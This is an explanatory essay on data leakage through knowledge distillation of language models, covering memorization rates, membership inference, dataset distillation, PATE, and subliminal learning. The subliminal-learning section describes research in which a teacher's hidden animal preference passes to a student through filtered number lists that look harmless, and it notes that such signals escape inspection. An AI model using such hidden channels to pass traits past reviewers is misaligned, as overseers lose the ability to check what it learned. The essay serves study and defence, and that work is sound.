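Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on a million web passages from the public FineWeb collection. They then used it as the teacher to train a version with 1.4 billion parameters on the same passages by soft distillation. For comparison, they trained another copy of the small model directly on the passages. The table shows the percentage of passages that each model continued word for word for 50 tokens, and includes results for two other model families.

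| Model | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Small model trained directly | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Teacher | 0.33 | 8.90 | 3.45 |

The students also predicted new text better than the directly trained models, so they hadn't simply learned less. Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the training target. Direct training pushes a small model to give the actual next word a high probability even when it has little basis to expect it, whereas a distilled model can remain uncertain. Raising the temperature reduced memorization further.

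Of the 706 passages that the Pythia students reproduced, the teacher and the directly trained model had both memorized 676. These were mostly repetitive texts that compress well. When the team removed all 706 from the distillation data but kept the same teacher, the new student reproduced only four passages, all of them new.

Hard distillation led to the same overall rate of 0.07 percent but passed on more of what only the teacher had memorized. Among passages that the teacher reproduced and the directly trained model did not, the soft-distilled students reproduced 18 and the hard-distilled student reproduced 50. In hard distillation, the teacher can output a memorized passage in full, and the student then trains on it.

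### Why translation students memorized more

In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) found the opposite with hard distillation. They trained teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, and students on the same source sentences with the teachers' translations. The students reproduced the original translations 3.4 percent more often than models of the same size trained on the originals.

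They also measured extractive memorization, in which a model gives the complete original translation after seeing at most 75 percent of the source sentence. For example, a student added "national football team" to a Polish phrase about Trinidad and Tobago after the words for football were cut off. The share of exact matches that were extractive was 57 percent higher for the students than for the other models. Both figures are relative increases.

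Hard distillation alone can't explain the conflict, since it also reduced memorization in the Pythia experiment. A more likely cause is the difference in how much original text reached the students. The translation teachers reproduced 18.4 percent of the original translations, so the students trained on exact copies of those. The Pythia teacher reproduced only 0.33 percent of the 50-token continuations.

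The tasks also differ. A short sentence may have only one or two good translations, so a better translator will match the original more often without having memorized it. The students translated better than the directly trained models, which could explain the 3.4 percent but hardly the 57 percent, because skill at translation doesn't supply words missing from the source. The training differed too. The translation models started from scratch, while the Pythia models had already been trained on English and made only a few passes over the new text. Neither study tested the other's task, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

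The exact form of distillation matters too. Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, fine-tuned a GPT-2 teacher on 10,000 instructions with answers and trained smaller students on the same instructions. The teacher reproduced 65.4 percent of the tested answers word for word. The students' rates were:

| Training method | 760 million parameters | 120 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the original answers | 52.3% | 33.0% |
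| Soft distillation | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Hard distillation | 31.5% | 12.9% |
| Reverse divergence | 9.0% | 6.0% |

The last method swaps the student and teacher in the divergence formula. This penalizes the student lightly for leaving out some of the teacher's likely words, but heavily for choosing words that are unlikely under the teacher. Soft distillation works poorly for the larger student, perhaps because Singh's version also trained on the original answers. The exact percentages may not carry over to other settings because they come from one small data set and old models.

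A low rate in these experiments does not justify giving the student a less restrictive label than its teacher. All three studies trained the student on the teacher's training documents, or parts of them. If those documents were confidential, the student would need their label regardless of the teacher's label.

### Students that never see the documents

When the student trains only on other text, anything it learns about B must come through the teacher. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, split 11,000 instruction examples into halves and trained the teacher on one and the student on the other. They tried to tell from the student which examples the teacher had seen. Depending on the distillation method, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. Methods that used reverse divergence leaked less than those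 that used ordinary divergence, and smaller students leaked less than larger ones.

The attacks identified few individual examples with confidence. Against the largest GPT-2 student, they detected an average of only 7.4 percent of the teacher's training examples at a threshold that falsely flagged 5 percent of unseen examples. Still, some of the teacher's examples left a trace in the student, which never trained on them.

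On-policy distillation allows an intermediate case, in which the student sees the question but only the teacher sees the confidential answer. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested 15 such students on mathematics, medicine and programming. Their attack identified training records with an average AUC of 0.875. The attacker already has the question and answer, and trains up to eight comparison models. Because the students had trained on the questions, the attack may partly have detected the questions rather than the answers, so the result doesn't show how much information about the answers reached the students.

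Lu and colleagues also tried differentially private training with ε of about 8 per record. This reduced the AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51, but also removed most of the benefit of distillation. The gain fell from 3.98 percentage points to 0.04 on a medical test and from 5 points to 1.67 on a mathematics test.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, give the clearest evidence that facts can pass to a student that never saw them. They trained a GPT-2 teacher on 6,000 random number sequences, each with a random category out of 1,000. There was no pattern to learn, so the teacher had to memorize the list. Students then received some of the sequences with the teacher's probabilities for all 1,000 categories:

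| Share of the list given to the student | Correct categories for the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 65% |

Guessing would give 0.1 percent. A simpler model shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher has d weights w and computes the score w · x for an input x. The scores for d linearly independent inputs determine all the weights, just as exact similarity scores determine an embedding. A student that matches those scores exactly has the same weights as the teacher, including everything the teacher memorized. Language models are much more complicated, and the GPT-2 students did not recover the whole list.

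A higher temperature increased leakage in these experiments but reduced memorization in the Pythia study. Raising the temperature makes the teacher's output probabilities more even. This makes a student less likely to reproduce a passage it trained on, but it also reveals more about the teacher's small probabilities, which contain traces of other records. A company therefore can't rely on one temperature setting to prevent both kinds of leak.

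Hard distillation gives the student less information per token, but the teacher's output may still contain a confidential fact. If a public prompt mentions Falcon, the answer from a teacher trained on B may include the launch date. Barbero and colleagues point out that distillation is partly indirect training on the teacher's original data, because models reproduce some of it. They trained a new model on text generated by another model and recovered a meaningful part of that model's performance.

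### A preference hidden in numbers

Reading the teacher's answers before training would catch a launch date, but a team led by Alex Cloud found in 2025 that other information can pass through answers that look harmless. They named the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a student with the same original weights on 10,000 of the remaining answers and ask it for its favourite animal.

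In one test, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. But without the standard instructions that had preceded every training example, the share was only 12.9 percent.

A short calculation suggests why unrelated data can work. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let training change the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For an input x, let the matrix J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

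ηJᵀJΔ.

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative, whatever x is. The student therefore moves toward the teacher or stays where it is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a general theorem of this kind by Cloud's team and demonstrate the effect on seven new tasks. The theorem covers a single small step. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes, it doesn't guarantee the same result over a whole training run.

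Later experiments disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on adapter size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), three animal preferences did not pass from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary, and cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

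Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to most of these limits. They got the effect when training all the weights, and also between models with different starting weights, sizes and designs, though it was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97 percent of the students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and order of training data, 19 percent did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Numbers drawn at random with the teacher's frequencies still produced 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia models, so shuffling doesn't always remove the signal.

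Inspection therefore can't show that distillation data is safe to release. A reviewer could read every list of numbers and find nothing, because the signal lies in how often certain numbers occur. The lists need the teacher's label, whatever they contain, because the teacher generated them. Using a teacher from another model family weakens the effect but doesn't justify labeling the lists public.

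These experiments mainly tested preferences, so they don't show that a student can learn a launch date from lists of numbers. Preferences affect many of the teacher's outputs and contain little information. Choosing one animal out of ten takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, compared with 13.3 bits for a four-digit PIN. A fact that the teacher uses only when asked about Falcon may leave much less of a trace in unrelated output.

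### Letting many teachers vote

Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), a method that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives distillation a proven bound on leakage. The company divides its confidential documents into separate parts and trains one teacher on each. The teachers vote on the answer to each public question. A program adds random noise to each answer's vote count and reveals only the answer with the highest noisy count. The student trains on the public questions and these answers. The company releases the student but keeps the teachers and the exact votes secret.

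Each document can influence only one teacher, so replacing it can change only one vote. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ, each answer is differentially private with ε = 2γ and δ = 0. Suppose 100 teachers vote yes or no and γ is 0.05, so that ε is 0.1 per question:

| Votes | Chance that noise reverses the result |
|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 3% |
| 60 to 40 | 28% |
| 51 to 49 | 48% |

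The student mostly learns what many teachers found independently. A secret known to one teacher rarely decides a vote.

The bound covers everything in a teacher's part of the data at once. If the company puts all emails, minutes and drafts about a merger in the same part, together they can still change only one vote per question. The bound therefore still holds for a secret that appears in ten documents, provided the company can find all of them. The company also needs enough data to train a hundred or so useful teachers.

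Total privacy loss grows with the number of questions the teachers answer. By simple addition, 100 questions in the example give ε = 10, though a more careful analysis gives a lower total when the teachers largely agree. PATE works well for sorting messages into a few categories, but a written answer of 1,000 tokens, with a vote on each token, would give ε = 100 by simple addition. Questions to the finished student add nothing to the total because they use no further votes, but releasing the student is still a declassification.

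### What a recipient can check

Suppose Bob receives a student model with a note that it derives only from public data. The supplier can sign a record that lists the teacher, the prompts and all other training data, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. Bob can then check who signed the record and whether his copy of the weights matches it, but not whether the list is complete. An auditor could repeat the training and compare the results, but would need access to the teacher and all the data, including the teacher's own training data.

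Bob can also test the model with membership inference, but that requires a candidate document, and he doesn't have B. Carol does, so she could run the test for him. A clear positive result, checked against suitable controls, would be evidence that the note is false, but a negative result would not confirm that the note is true.

Egan and colleagues propose testing for unknown traits by fine-tuning copies of one model on several data sets from the same teacher and looking for a weight change common to all the copies. The method recovered hidden animal preferences without the preferences being specified in advance. But it requires the teacher's data sets as well as the student, and it always finds some shared change, whether or not there is a trait. They therefore describe it as screening, not certification.

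A claim of differential privacy is even harder to check from the weights. The value of ε describes how a training program behaves over all its possible random outcomes, and Bob has only one of them. Training without privacy protection could have produced the same weights. His main evidence is the supplier's record, and without a record he can trust, he should treat the model like an unlabeled chunk.
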